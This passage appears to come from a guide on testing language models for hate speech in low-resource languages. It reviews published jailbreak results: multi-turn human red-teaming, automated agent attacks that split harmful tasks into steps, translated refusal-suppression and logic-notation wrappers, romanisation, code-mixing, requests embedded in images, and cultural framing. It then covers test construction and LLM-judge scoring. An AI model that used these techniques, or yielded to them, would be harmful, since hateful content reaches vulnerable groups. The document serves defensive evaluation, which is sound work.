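Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such attacks succeed in low-resource languages. Their measures of translation quality correlate strongly with success (0.87 to 0.92), and human testers did better than the machine translations. But human testers also did better in English, where there was no translation to correct, and the gain there (15.32 points) was larger than in isiZulu (12.65) or isiXhosa (12.31). The largest gain (20.04 points) was in Afrikaans, where machine translation was already at its best. Much of the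 improvement must therefore come from people's ability to respond to what the model says.

The comparison also favors the human testers because they used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, while the averages for fixed messages include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which resisted most often. The testers decided for themselves when a conversation had become harmful. The three isiZulu speakers' success rates ranged from 29.17% to 78.79%, a spread larger than the gap between English and isiZulu. Only one person tested Kiswahili, so its one-point gain is weak evidence about the language. A team that hires testers should therefore hire several for each language and report each tester's results separately.

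Developers have since replaced all seven models, and Marx and Dunaiski publish no separate rates for hate speech, although it was one of their categories. The exact percentages are therefore of limited use today. Conversations worked so much better than single requests that the difference would probably hold for newer models, but a team would have to check.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It covered GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. An automated attacker took on a harmless-looking identity, divided a harmful task into steps and adapted its messages after each refusal. It could try up to ten plans, each with up to ten messages.

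Talokar and colleagues compared how soon an attack first succeeded in each language and in English for the same harmful task. Only five of the 18 comparisons showed a clear difference. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to attack in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi and Telugu. French has far more resources than Telugu, so these results do not follow the order that Deng and colleagues found in 2023.

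The agents did harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages, so a general lack of ability cannot explain why the low-resource languages were not more dangerous. Lack of ability may partly explain the Qwen results, because that model often used its tools incorrectly outside English and so failed to complete the harmful task. Human annotators checked a sample of the automatic judgements and mostly agreed with them.

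This is good evidence against a general rule that safeguards are weaker in languages with fewer resources, but it doesn't prove that language makes no difference. For GPT-5.1, the risk at each attempt in Hindi could plausibly be anywhere from almost the same as in English to nearly twice as high. Getting a chatbot to write one hateful paragraph is also very different from getting an agent to complete a chain of illegal steps, because it needs no tools and much less competence.

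### Translating other attacks

Attackers can also combine translation with a trick that works in a single message. Atil and colleagues tried two published methods. One restates the request in formal logic notation, and the other surrounds it with text intended to discourage a refusal. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to HarmBench requests without an attack and with the second method.

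| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Bengali | Plain, Swahili | Attack, English | Attack, Bengali | Attack, Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 82.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 47.5 | 87.5 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 94.5 | 72.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 99.5 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
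| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 99.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 |

In tests by Atil and colleagues, the attack worked much better in Bengali and Swahili than in English on the three stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every English version but gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the Swahili ones, even though plain Swahili requests had almost always failed. On the three smaller models, the English safeguards failed almost completely, while weaker command of Bengali and Swahili seems to have protected the models a little. Atil and colleagues conclude that languages with more resources are safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to attack, which describes only the smaller models.

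This is the most worrying result for a team that uses a strong commercial model, because a test with plain translated requests would have missed the problem. In Bengali, the attack raised GPT-4o's rate from 8% to 82%. The exact attack text is now old, and developers may have trained newer models to recognise it, but they may have done so mainly in English, as Claude Sonnet 4's results suggest had happened before.

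The logic method, by contrast, made GPT-4o answer unsafely about as often in English (61%) as in Bengali (63%) or Swahili (62%). On Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded for 80% of the English requests but only 12% of the Swahili ones. An attack that requires the model to interpret unusual notation depends on the model's ability in the language used, so results from one translated attack do not show how well all others would work.

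Even between two languages with abundant resources, changing the language can make an attack more or less likely to succeed, depending on the model. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared American English with Mexican Spanish on 363 harmful scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Human translators prepared the Spanish prompts, and nine native speakers of each language rated the answers. Any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack. With text alone, switching from English to Spanish lowered the success rate from 17.7% to 10.5% for GPT-5 and from 55.4% to 33.3% for Mistral's Pixtral Large. The rate rose from 30.5% to 36.4% for Alibaba's Qwen Omni and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about 12%.

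Pixtral was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish, so a team that chose between the two on English results would have picked Qwen Omni, the worse choice for Mexican users. Role-play in particular worked less well in Spanish. It should have worked better if safeguards recognised such tricks only in English, which counts against Ford and colleagues' suggestion that safety training makes models sensitive to English rhetoric. The prompts may have lost some force in translation, because the translators kept close to the English and did not adapt them to Mexican culture. An attacker who wrote in Spanish from the start might do better.

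Changing the language of an attack can multiply its effect, reduce it or make little difference, as with the persuasive wording that Mondal and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1. The result depends on the model and the attack, so a team needs to test each combination it cares about rather than adjust English results by a fixed amount.

### Scripts, mixtures and images

Everyday habits such as writing Hindi in Latin letters or switching between languages can also get a request past a safeguard. Ifebi and colleagues tested three changes besides plain translation: converting translated requests into another script, translating only the harmful words of an English sentence, and translating requests back and forth to produce the slightly odd wording typical of machine translation.

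Writing the requests in Latin letters made the greatest difference. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of Hindi requests in their usual script, 48% after repeated translation and 99% in Latin letters. For Korean requests to Aya, the rates were 14%, 51% and 98%. Llama also failed to refuse 97% of Chinese requests in Latin letters, though it otherwise refused most requests in Chinese.

The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because Ifebi and colleagues again counted any response except a refusal as a successful attack. A model that cannot read romanised Korean may give a fluent answer about something else instead of refusing. They also used software to romanise the text, and people would often spell it differently. The results are also odd for languages that already use Latin letters. Qwen refused 10% of the plain Scottish Gaelic requests but all of the "transliterated" ones, although the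 conversion should hardly have altered them. Something other than the script must have changed, so these results are not good evidence that transliteration makes such languages safer.

The success of translating only the harmful words depended less on a language's script or resources. Llama failed to refuse 82% of such requests with Yoruba words and 85% with Zulu words, and Aya failed to refuse 62% of each. Here, too, a model may have answered the English part of a sentence without understanding the rest. The mixtures were also artificial, because the software translated isolated words and left the rest of the sentence in English, whereas real code-mixing follows habits that speakers share. A Tamil speaker can write a hateful request in more convincing Tamil-English than a translation program can, and a test should include such requests.

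*PHANTOM* (2026), which tested models that accept both text and images, found that translation helped an attacker only as long as the model still understood the request. Success rates fell sharply when several languages were mixed. DeepSeek-VL2's rate dropped from 60.4% for the original prompts to 10.3% in Farsi, whereas Ministral-3-14B's stayed near 80% in nearly all the languages. Ministral-3-14B presumably understood the translations better, which made it more useful to an attacker.

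If the product accepts images, a team should also test requests that appear as text in a picture, which a filter that checks only typed text would miss. *Beyond Words* (2025) tested seven languages and found that putting requests in images raised attack success rates and reduced refusals, especially in lower-resource languages such as Slovenian, Czech and Valencian. Ford and colleagues found that attacks with openly harmful images became more effective in Spanish, although role-play attacks became less effective.

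### Changing more than the language

Some tests that find large gaps between languages change the request and the setting as well as the language. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash refused harmful requests in English and four West African languages, recording the results in January 2026. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. If translation alone caused these differences, they would be strong evidence that a recent commercial model still had the weakness seen in 2023.

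But the English requests were blunt questions, while many of those in the other languages had a cultural setting, such as a traditional story or a historical drama, which can itself work as a jailbreak. Faruna reports that language mattered more than the setting, but gives no rates for English requests with the same setting, so the two effects cannot be separated. Writing the requests directly in Yoruba or Hausa was still sensible, because local users would not phrase them like translated English.

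The method of counting refusals adds to the uncertainty. A program searched the answers for English phrases of apology or refusal and also counted very short answers as refusals. If Gemini wrote a long refusal in Igala, the program would count it as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this problem, which could produce a gap between English and the other languages even if the model refused equally often in all of them. The test had only 14 requests per language, and none of its four categories was hate speech. The paper documents one harmful answer in each West African language, which shows that the weakness exists but not how large it is.

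Faruna defines "drift" as the proportion of English refusals that disappear in another language. By that definition, a fall in refusals from 90% in English to 35% in Igala gives a score of about 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. A team comparing its own model with these results should use the refusal rates rather than the published drift scores.

To measure what changing the language adds, a tester needs to send the same request in both languages, with the same setting and the same number of messages. A second set of requests, written by native speakers, can then show what the translated test misses. Someone who reads the language needs to check the answers to both sets, because software that recognizes refusals only by English apologies can't tell a refusal in Igala from a hateful paragraph in Igala.

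## Building a hate speech test for one language

A team working in Tamil or Amharic is unlikely to find a ready-made test that fits its product. The datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Nearly 90% of the datasets include a class 5 language such as English or Spanish, but only 7.7% include one from class 0. Fewer than 11% include a Dravidian language such as Tamil. Only 30% explicitly include adversarial cases (deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards), so it is often unclear whether a published test covers jailbreaks.

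These figures describe safety research in general up to June 2025, not hate speech alone, and the reviewers say they omitted papers that cover only one language. A useful collection of hateful posts in Amharic may therefore exist that they did not count, so it makes sense to look for one first.

A team building its own test first lists the groups at risk locally and collects the forms of hate they face. It then writes test cases, adds harmless cases that closely resemble them, asks native speakers to check everything, and keeps part of the test private for later use.

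### Choosing the groups

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that systems trained on English often fail to recognise caste slurs in South Asia, ethnic targeting in East Africa and sectarian incitement in the Middle East. They draw on other studies and report no new experiments. A test translated from English would probably have the same gap. HATECHECK, the English test set by Röttger and colleagues, covers women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A literal Tamil translation would contain nothing about caste, and a literal Amharic one would contain nothing about hostility between Ethiopia's ethnic groups.

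Later versions changed the list of groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) covers seven groups in each of ten languages, but the groups vary by language. Lower-caste people, for example, appear only in the Hindi cases. For *SGHateCheck*, Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) used advice from local experts and Singapore's laws on religious harmony and harmful speech to choose 14 groups, including Malay, Chinese and Indian people and followers of four religions.

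National law is a convenient starting point for choosing which groups a test should cover, but it can leave out people who need protection. For *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), two experts in each country consulted local legislation to suggest categories. The Thai list includes vulnerable workers, and the Philippine and Vietnamese lists include people living with HIV. The Indonesian list has no category for disability or age, although disabled Indonesians can still face abuse. A team should therefore also ask organisations that monitor abuse or support its victims which groups are attacked most.

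The test should also cover combinations of groups. One person whom Röttger and colleagues interviewed for HATECHECK described being targeted as a black woman, with abuse that was both racial and sexist. HATECHECK has no such cases, and a list of separate groups can easily miss them.

### Collecting the forms of hate

Once it has a list of groups, the team needs examples of how people attack them. Ibrahim and colleagues labelled posts from Ethiopia with a scheme from their earlier work that describes hate speech in three ways:

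- The target is the characteristic under attack, such as ethnicity, religion or gender.
- The type is what the text does, such as insult, threaten or incite.
- The nature is how the text does it, for example through a slur, a stereotype or irony.

A sarcastic compliment implying that an ethnic group never does honest work would have ethnicity as its target, insult as its type and irony as its nature. Labelling examples this way helps a team find gaps in its test. If the test has forty slurs against one religious group but no threats or irony, it will mostly measure whether the model avoids certain words.

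Ethiopian civil society and media experts helped Ibrahim and colleagues identify public figures who often face abuse. The team then collected comments on those figures' TikTok and YouTube videos, which gave them wording that people actually use, including English mixed with Amharic, Afaan Oromo or Tigrigna. But comments about politicians and celebrities may differ from what people say about their neighbours, so a test should also draw on other sources. Using real posts as models for new sentences is safer than copying them into the test. The platforms' terms prevented Ibrahim and colleagues from sharing the posts they collected, and a copied post may identify its writer or victim.

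Some words are hateful only in context, like the name of the fruit that serves as an insult in South-East Asia. Existing tests handle these words badly. HATECHECK consists of isolated statements, and the SEAHateCheck annotators flagged cases that depended on context so that the researchers could remove them. This makes the labels clearer but removes expressions that an outsider would miss. A team can keep such a word by adding a line or two of conversation that makes the meaning plain. The same word in a conversation about shopping makes a good harmless case.

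### Functional tests and harmless twins

A functional test is a set of cases that all check one ability. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. For example, HATECHECK has one test for hate that includes swearing and another for harmless swearing. A system that treats every swear word as hate would do well on the first and badly on the second, a problem that a single overall score could hide.

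Röttger and colleagues listed 59 abilities based on their interviews and earlier research, and kept the 29 that they could test with a single piece of English text and a clear right answer. They generated 3,495 of their original 3,901 cases from 460 templates they wrote, which are sentences with a blank for a group or a slur. Because only the name of the group changes, users can also check whether a system protects some groups less than others. One classifier the researchers trained correctly classified only 34.9% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups.

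Templates need care in languages where words change form more than they do in English. The German templates in Multilingual HateCheck have separate blanks for different genders, numbers and cases, because the words for a group change with each. Tamil nouns also take case endings. If a program inserts the basic form of a group's name into every template, many of the sentences will be ungrammatical, and a model's answers to them will be hard to interpret.

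The list of abilities to test may also have to change with the language. Multilingual HateCheck leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalents, and it adds tests for Arabic and Mandarin written in Latin letters. A team should ask native speakers whether their language has reclaimed insults before dropping that test, because a safeguard that blocks such insults penalises the people it should protect.

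These tests are demanding because they include harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. In HATECHECK, the two differ as little as possible, so a sentence that expresses hatred of immigrants has a counterpart in which the verb is "love". A system that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will classify both sentences the same way and get one wrong.

All these sets test classifiers, which only label sentences. To test a chatbot, a team has to turn the sentences into requests, as Hu and colleagues did with their reply, completion and rewriting tasks. If one case asks for a more engaging version of a hateful message, its twin can ask for a more engaging version of a message that condemns it. The model should refuse the first request, or remove the hate, and carry out the second.

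Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a functional test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness. A team therefore also needs to test its model on realistic requests that don't follow the templates.

### Translating cases or writing them locally

A team can have software translate an English test, ask people to translate it or ask local people to write new cases.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Typical errors |
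| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translation | Lowest | The groups and forms of hate in the English test | Changed meanings, bad grammar, irrelevant settings |
| Human translation | Higher, though software can supply a first draft | Mostly the same, with local substitutes for some expressions | Stiff wording, gaps where no equivalent exists |
| Local writing | Highest | Local groups, idioms and mixtures of languages | Overlooked forms of hate, results that are hard to compare with English |

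Many of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed relied on automatic translation alone. This is unreliable in a language that the software translates badly, because a model may fail to answer a garbled request and so appear safe.

SGHateCheck gives some idea of how much repair machine translation needs. Ng and colleagues translated HATECHECK's templates with ChatGPT and Google Translate, then had at least two bilingual translators per language review the results. The translators wrote about 25% of the final Singlish templates themselves, 32% of the Malay ones and 47% of the Tamil ones. (The Tamil share comes from the separate counts, which add up to more than the printed total.) They also dropped eight Malay and twelve Tamil templates. Machine translation thus saved the least work in Tamil, and would presumably save even less in a language with fewer resources.

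Translators can also replace an expression that has no direct equivalent. For one English swear word, the SGHateCheck translators sometimes used a different Malay expression of similar force. Even so, Ng and colleagues acknowledge that translated templates may not capture how people in Singapore express hate, and that single-language test cases do not reflect how often people there switch between languages.

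The sentences in Multilingual HateCheck are closer to local writing because native speakers with experience of hate speech research could adapt the English cases creatively. However, this means that scores in two languages are no longer strictly comparable, so a team still needs some faithful translations to compare Tamil with English.

Language models can also write test cases, more cheaply than people can. For SEAHateCheck, Ng and colleagues gave the South-East Asian model SEA-LION a few checked examples at a time, and it generated 19,802 new cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked 400 of these, and 72% reportedly met every quality requirement. The rate was 83% (13,579 of 16,415) for cases from human-checked translations, although a table in the same paper gives an average of 89%.

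The paper reports that 72% of the Indonesian cases met every requirement. That looks too high, because the cases scored on average only 0.47 out of 1 on the requirement that a case should test the intended ability. The researchers also chose SEA-LION because it refused fewer of their requests than another model, and any remaining refusals may have kept some kinds of hate out of the set. Model-written cases may still be useful for their casual wording, but people have to check each one, which uses up much of the saving.

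### When native speakers disagree

Native speakers should check every case, including those that another native speaker wrote. For SEAHateCheck, three annotators labelled each case as "hateful", "non-hateful" or "nonsensical" and flagged unnatural wording, after practising on 50 sample cases.

Five annotators checked each HATECHECK case, and at least four of them confirmed the intended label for 99.4% of the cases. Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22 cases. They also removed every case made from the same templates, so that no group would end up with fewer cases than the others. In total, they removed 173 cases.

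Annotators disagreed more often on Multilingual HateCheck, which had three annotators per case. Language experts reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the vast majority arose because an annotator had not followed the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues therefore kept every case and published every annotator's label, so that other researchers could apply a stricter rule for which cases to keep.

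SEAHateCheck keeps a case only if all three annotators agree. This gives clean labels, but it probably also makes the test easier, because people are most likely to disagree about irony, hints and coded words. Not all disagreements are mistakes, either. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that people from different cultures can judge the same text differently, especially on politics and religion. If two annotators from a majority community see a harmless joke and the third, who belongs to the group in question, sees an insult, a majority vote may well give the wrong answer.

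It is therefore sensible to recruit some annotators from the groups on the list and to record each person's label and reasons. The team can correct plain mistakes, then put the cases that remain disputed in a separate set and report that set separately. Deleting these cases would hide the kinds of text on which the model most needs checking.

This work can also harm the people who do it, particularly if they belong to the groups under attack. Ibrahim and colleagues offered their annotators one-to-one support and told them where to find professional help. Röttger and colleagues paid HATECHECK's annotators £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, including for training and meetings. If a language has few available annotators, the same two or three people may end up reading all the abuse. Short sessions and the right to skip a case without giving a reason would help.

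### What to publish and what to hide

HATECHECK, Multilingual HateCheck and SGHateCheck are all available online, which lets other researchers find errors and compare systems. But developers may include the published cases in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then do well on the test without being safer. Published templates can also help someone mass-produce hateful sentences about any group.

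A team can reduce these risks by publishing its list of abilities, its guidelines and its harmless cases, and giving the hateful cases only to researchers who ask for them. It should also hide part of the test from its own developers. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers create training examples similar to the cases a model gets wrong. This may well improve the model, but the cases that guided the training can no longer show whether it has also improved on other cases. Hidden cases can show this if they come from different templates, because a sentence that differs from a training example only in the name of the group is hardly new.

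### A plan for 600 cases

Suppose a team in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu wants to test a Tamil chatbot. After talking to local organisations, it chooses five groups: Dalits (the people whom the caste system ranks lowest), Muslims, women, transgender people and migrant workers from northern India. It writes 400 risky requests, to which a model might respond with hate speech, and 200 harmless requests that each closely resemble a risky one.

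| Part of the test | Risky requests | Harmless twins | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the five groups | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Each of the four tasks | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Tamil letters | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Latin letters | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Tamil mixed with English | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Whole test | 400 | 200 | 600 |

**Groups.** With 80 risky requests per group, a measured hateful response rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small difference between groups. If the team covered 14 groups, as SGHateCheck does, each would have only 28 or 29 risky requests, and the margin would grow to about 11 points. Even if the model gave no hateful answers to the 80 requests about Dalits, its true rate could be almost 4%.

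**Tasks.** In two of the four tasks, the user does not want hate speech, and the model has to reply to a hateful remark or summarise a discussion that contains one. In the other two, the user wants hate speech and asks the model to rewrite a hateful message or write a new one. This gives 200 risky requests for each kind of user, and the team can report their results separately.

**Scripts.** Tamil letters get the largest share because they are the standard way to write the language, but a team with records of how its users type would do better to follow those. The requests in Latin letters repeat 120 of those in Tamil letters, so any difference in results between the two versions must come from the script. The repetition also gives the test less variety than its size suggests, so the true margins of error are somewhat wider than those given here. Local writers compose the mixed requests from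 scratch so that the Tamil-English is natural.

**Harmless twins.** HATECHECK also has about two hateful cases for every harmless one. The team needs more risky requests than harmless twins because it will compare hateful response rates by group, task and script, but mainly needs one overall figure for over-refusal. With 200 twins, a measured over-refusal rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The 40 twins per group are enough to detect only large differences between groups, such as when a model refuses most questions about caste.

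The team hides 120 of the 600 cases (80 risky requests and 40 twins), spread evenly over the groups and tasks. It keeps each twin in the same part as its request, and keeps versions of a request in different scripts together, so that no hidden case has a near-copy in the visible part. The hidden part is too small to give a reliable rate for each group, but it would show whether a large improvement on the visible cases was real.

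Native speakers will reject some of the cases when they check them. If they reject the same share as in SEAHateCheck, the team will have to write about 725 cases to end up with 600. With three annotators per case, that makes about 2,175 judgements, or roughly 36 hours of reading at one minute each. Even a small team can manage this, though it should spread the hours over several weeks and more than three people.

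## Scoring the answers and reading the result

People or software must label the chatbot's 600 answers before the team in Tamil Nadu can calculate the hateful response rate. Labeling mistakes can change this rate by several percentage points.

### Three labels

Annotators need at least three labels: hateful, safe and unintelligible. An answer is hateful if it meets the team's definition of hate speech, even if it opens with a warning. A safe answer makes sense and contains no hate, so refusals and counter-speech both count. The unintelligible label is for garbled text and for answers that have nothing to do with the request. If a garbled sentence contains a slur that readers would recognise, it should still count as hateful.

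Suppose a model asked for hate speech in Tamil gives 40 hateful answers, 30 refusals and 30 garbled answers. Its hateful response rate is 40% of all answers, or 57% of the 70 intelligible ones. The 40% rate describes what users see now, but the 57% rate is a better guide to what they might see if the next version writes better Tamil. If the garbled answers became readable and divided in the same way as the others, about 57% of all answers would be hateful, even if nobody had weakened the safeguards.

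With only two labels, annotators would probably put garbled answers under "safe". The team would then report that 60% of the answers were safe, when the model had refused only 30% of the requests. It is best to publish the safe rate, the refusal rate and the number of garbled answers. Marx and Dunaiski found that garbled text was a problem in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for 12 South Asian languages, uses four labels: safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. The team will need refusals recorded separately to measure over-refusal later.

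### People, judges and toxicity scorers

Native speakers who know the team's definition are the best judges available. If three of them each label all 600 answers at a minute per answer, the work takes 30 hours in total. That is manageable once, but not after every update to the model. Most researchers therefore use software. Of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 26 relied on automated evaluation alone and four on people alone. Twenty-three of the reviewed studies used LLM judges. The reviewers warn that using one language model to assess another can be circular, and that a jailbreak may mislead the judge as well as the tested model.

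Toxicity classifiers are an older way to score answers. Perspective API, which Röttger and colleagues tested on HATECHECK, gives each text a score between 0 and 1. It is cheap and fast, but it measures toxicity rather than hate speech and covers few languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) lists Hindi and Indonesian among them, but not Tamil, Malay or Amharic.

Even in the languages it covers, Perspective's scores are hard to compare. *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, found that translations of the same English prompts consistently scored as more toxic in some languages than in others. Translation errors may explain part of this, but a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 does not mean the same thing in every language. The report also cites evidence that Perspective's scores for one set of English prompts changed substantially between 2020 and 2023. A new project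 should not depend on Perspective, because the service will end after December 31, 2026, without direct support for moving to a replacement, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### How well judges agree with people

The simplest check on a judge is the percentage of answers it labels the same way a person does. This can be misleading when hate is rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hateful, a judge that labels everything "safe" matches the human labels 95% of the time but misses all 50 hateful answers.

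Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that labels everything "safe" has a kappa of 0.

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, used a weighted version of kappa, which treats a small difference between two scores as less serious than a large one. Their test set has about 1,100 toxic prompts and outputs in each of 28 languages, and professional annotators scored them for eight kinds of harm. The annotators' average agreement with each other was only 0.62, so even people who follow the same guidelines often differ.

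Ten models then scored the same prompts. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to the annotators, with an average kappa 0.22 below theirs. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, matched the annotators' majority label more often than any other model, but ranked second to last by kappa. One label was so common that a model could often match the majority by repeating it. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but were poor at recognising bias and attacks on people's identity, the categories closest to hate speech. A good overall score therefore would not show that a model recognises hate speech well.

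For every model, agreement was lower in lower-resource languages than in high-resource ones, by up to about 10%. The drop could be larger in Amharic because it has fewer resources than nearly all the languages in RTP-LX. The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

More recent studies have tried newer judges. Mondal and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for the answers to their persuasive requests. In *IndicSafe*, bilingual speakers checked 5% of GPT-4o's labels. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether judges could detect when a model had complied with a request to write misinformation.

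| Source | Judge | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| de Wynter and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Scores for eight kinds of harm | Kappa about 0.40 on average |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Hateful or not | 93.25% of 400 items |
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | One of four labels | Kappa about 0.64 |
| Mondal and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Safe or unsafe | Kappa 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali, 0.81 in Marathi |
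| *To Lie or Not to Lie?* | Three models | Compliance or refusal | Usually above 85%, lower and more variable in Igbo |

Newer judges seem to do better, but they also had an easier task, since deciding whether an answer is unsafe is simpler than scoring it for eight kinds of harm. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports a study of Indian languages in which average agreement with people was 0.49 when the judge compared two answers and 0.31 when it rated answers one at a time. Bengali was among the worst languages for both tasks, although Mondal and colleagues' judge did very well in it. A team that looks up a judge's reliability in Bengali therefore also needs to know what the judge had to decide.

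The percentages in the table are harder to interpret than the kappas. The 93.25% agreement on Hu and colleagues' 400 items would mean a kappa of about 0.87 if half the items were hateful, but could mean one of about 0.29 if only 5% were. Hu and colleagues report neither the share of hateful items nor the agreement for each language.

GPT-4o mini, the judge, correctly labelled 98.7% of the ready-made HATECHECK and SGHateCheck sentences in English, 98.5% in Chinese, 96.3% in Singlish, 93.7% in Malay and 93.3% in Tamil. Its error rate was about five times as high in Tamil as in English, even though the sentences were written to have a clear label.

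GPT-4o mini also labelled its own answers. If it does not recognise a Tamil phrase as demeaning, it may write the phrase and then label it safe, which would make its measured rate of hate speech too low. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) used Llama Guard as a second judge to check its comparison of two safety methods. The new method still did better, though in one case the results were close (4.61% against 4.65%). A second judge is less useful if it was also trained mainly on English, because both judges may miss the same phrases.

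### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A team can correct a rate if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of hateful answers that the judge labels hateful. Specificity is the share of other answers that it labels not hateful. Safe and unintelligible answers both count as not hateful. To estimate the two figures, native speakers label a sample of the model's answers without seeing the judge's labels.

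Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 20% of a model's Tamil answers as hateful. The corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%. In a set of 1,000 answers, about 273 are hateful. The judge correctly flags 164 of these and wrongly flags 36 of the other 727, for a total of 200.

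The team needs to estimate sensitivity and specificity from its own model's answers rather than from a published set of sentences, because the rates can differ between the two. In Hu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o mini flagged only 0.37% of its own Tamil replies. With a specificity of about 93% on those replies, it would have flagged nearly 7% of them even if none were hateful. It must therefore raise far fewer false alarms on replies than its 93.3% accuracy on ready-made sentences might suggest.

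The correction can also make the estimate less accurate. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, shrinks as the judge gets worse. Dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any error in the numerator, and dividing by 0.10 multiplies it by ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that the denominator can also vary with the model being judged. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using the same correction for two models can make the worse one appear better. The paper did not study languages, but the same reasoning suggests estimating the judge's accuracy separately in Tamil and English, and again for each new model.

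It may be better to score a small test without a judge. Lee and colleagues compared measuring the rate directly from human labels with using the same number of labels to correct a judge that scores an unlimited number of answers. By their formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both hateful and harmless answers gives the more precise result only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. A well-protected model's rate should be far below 17%, so people should read all 600 answers before a release. The judge can score larger and more frequent tests between releases.

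### Margins of error

Even with perfect labels, a different selection of requests would have given a slightly different rate. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of cases)

If a team repeated the test many times with new requests of the same kind, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. GPT-4o mini wrote hateful posts for 44.95% of 1,871 Tamil sentences. The formula gives a margin of about 2.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 42.7% to 47.2%. With only 50 prompts, the same rate would have a margin of nearly 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 59%. To halve a margin, a team needs four times as many cases.

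The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but many sentences in Hu and colleagues' test share a template and differ only in the group they name. The figure of 2.3 points is therefore probably an underestimate.

The formula also fails when a model gives no hateful answers, because it produces a margin of zero. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a reasonable upper limit instead. If none of 50 prompts draws hate speech, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

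The simple interval is misleading when the judge makes mistakes. In the invented example, with 1,000 answers, the interval around the uncorrected 20% would run from about 17.5% to 22.5%, which excludes the corrected rate of 27%. Lee and colleagues' method accounts for the uncertainty in the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity. If the team had estimated sensitivity and specificity from 100 hateful and 100 other answers, the interval for the corrected rate would run from about 18% to 36%.

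### Asking more than once

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) took several answers to each prompt and reported the average toxicity, the average score of each prompt's most toxic answer, and how often a prompt drew at least one toxic answer.

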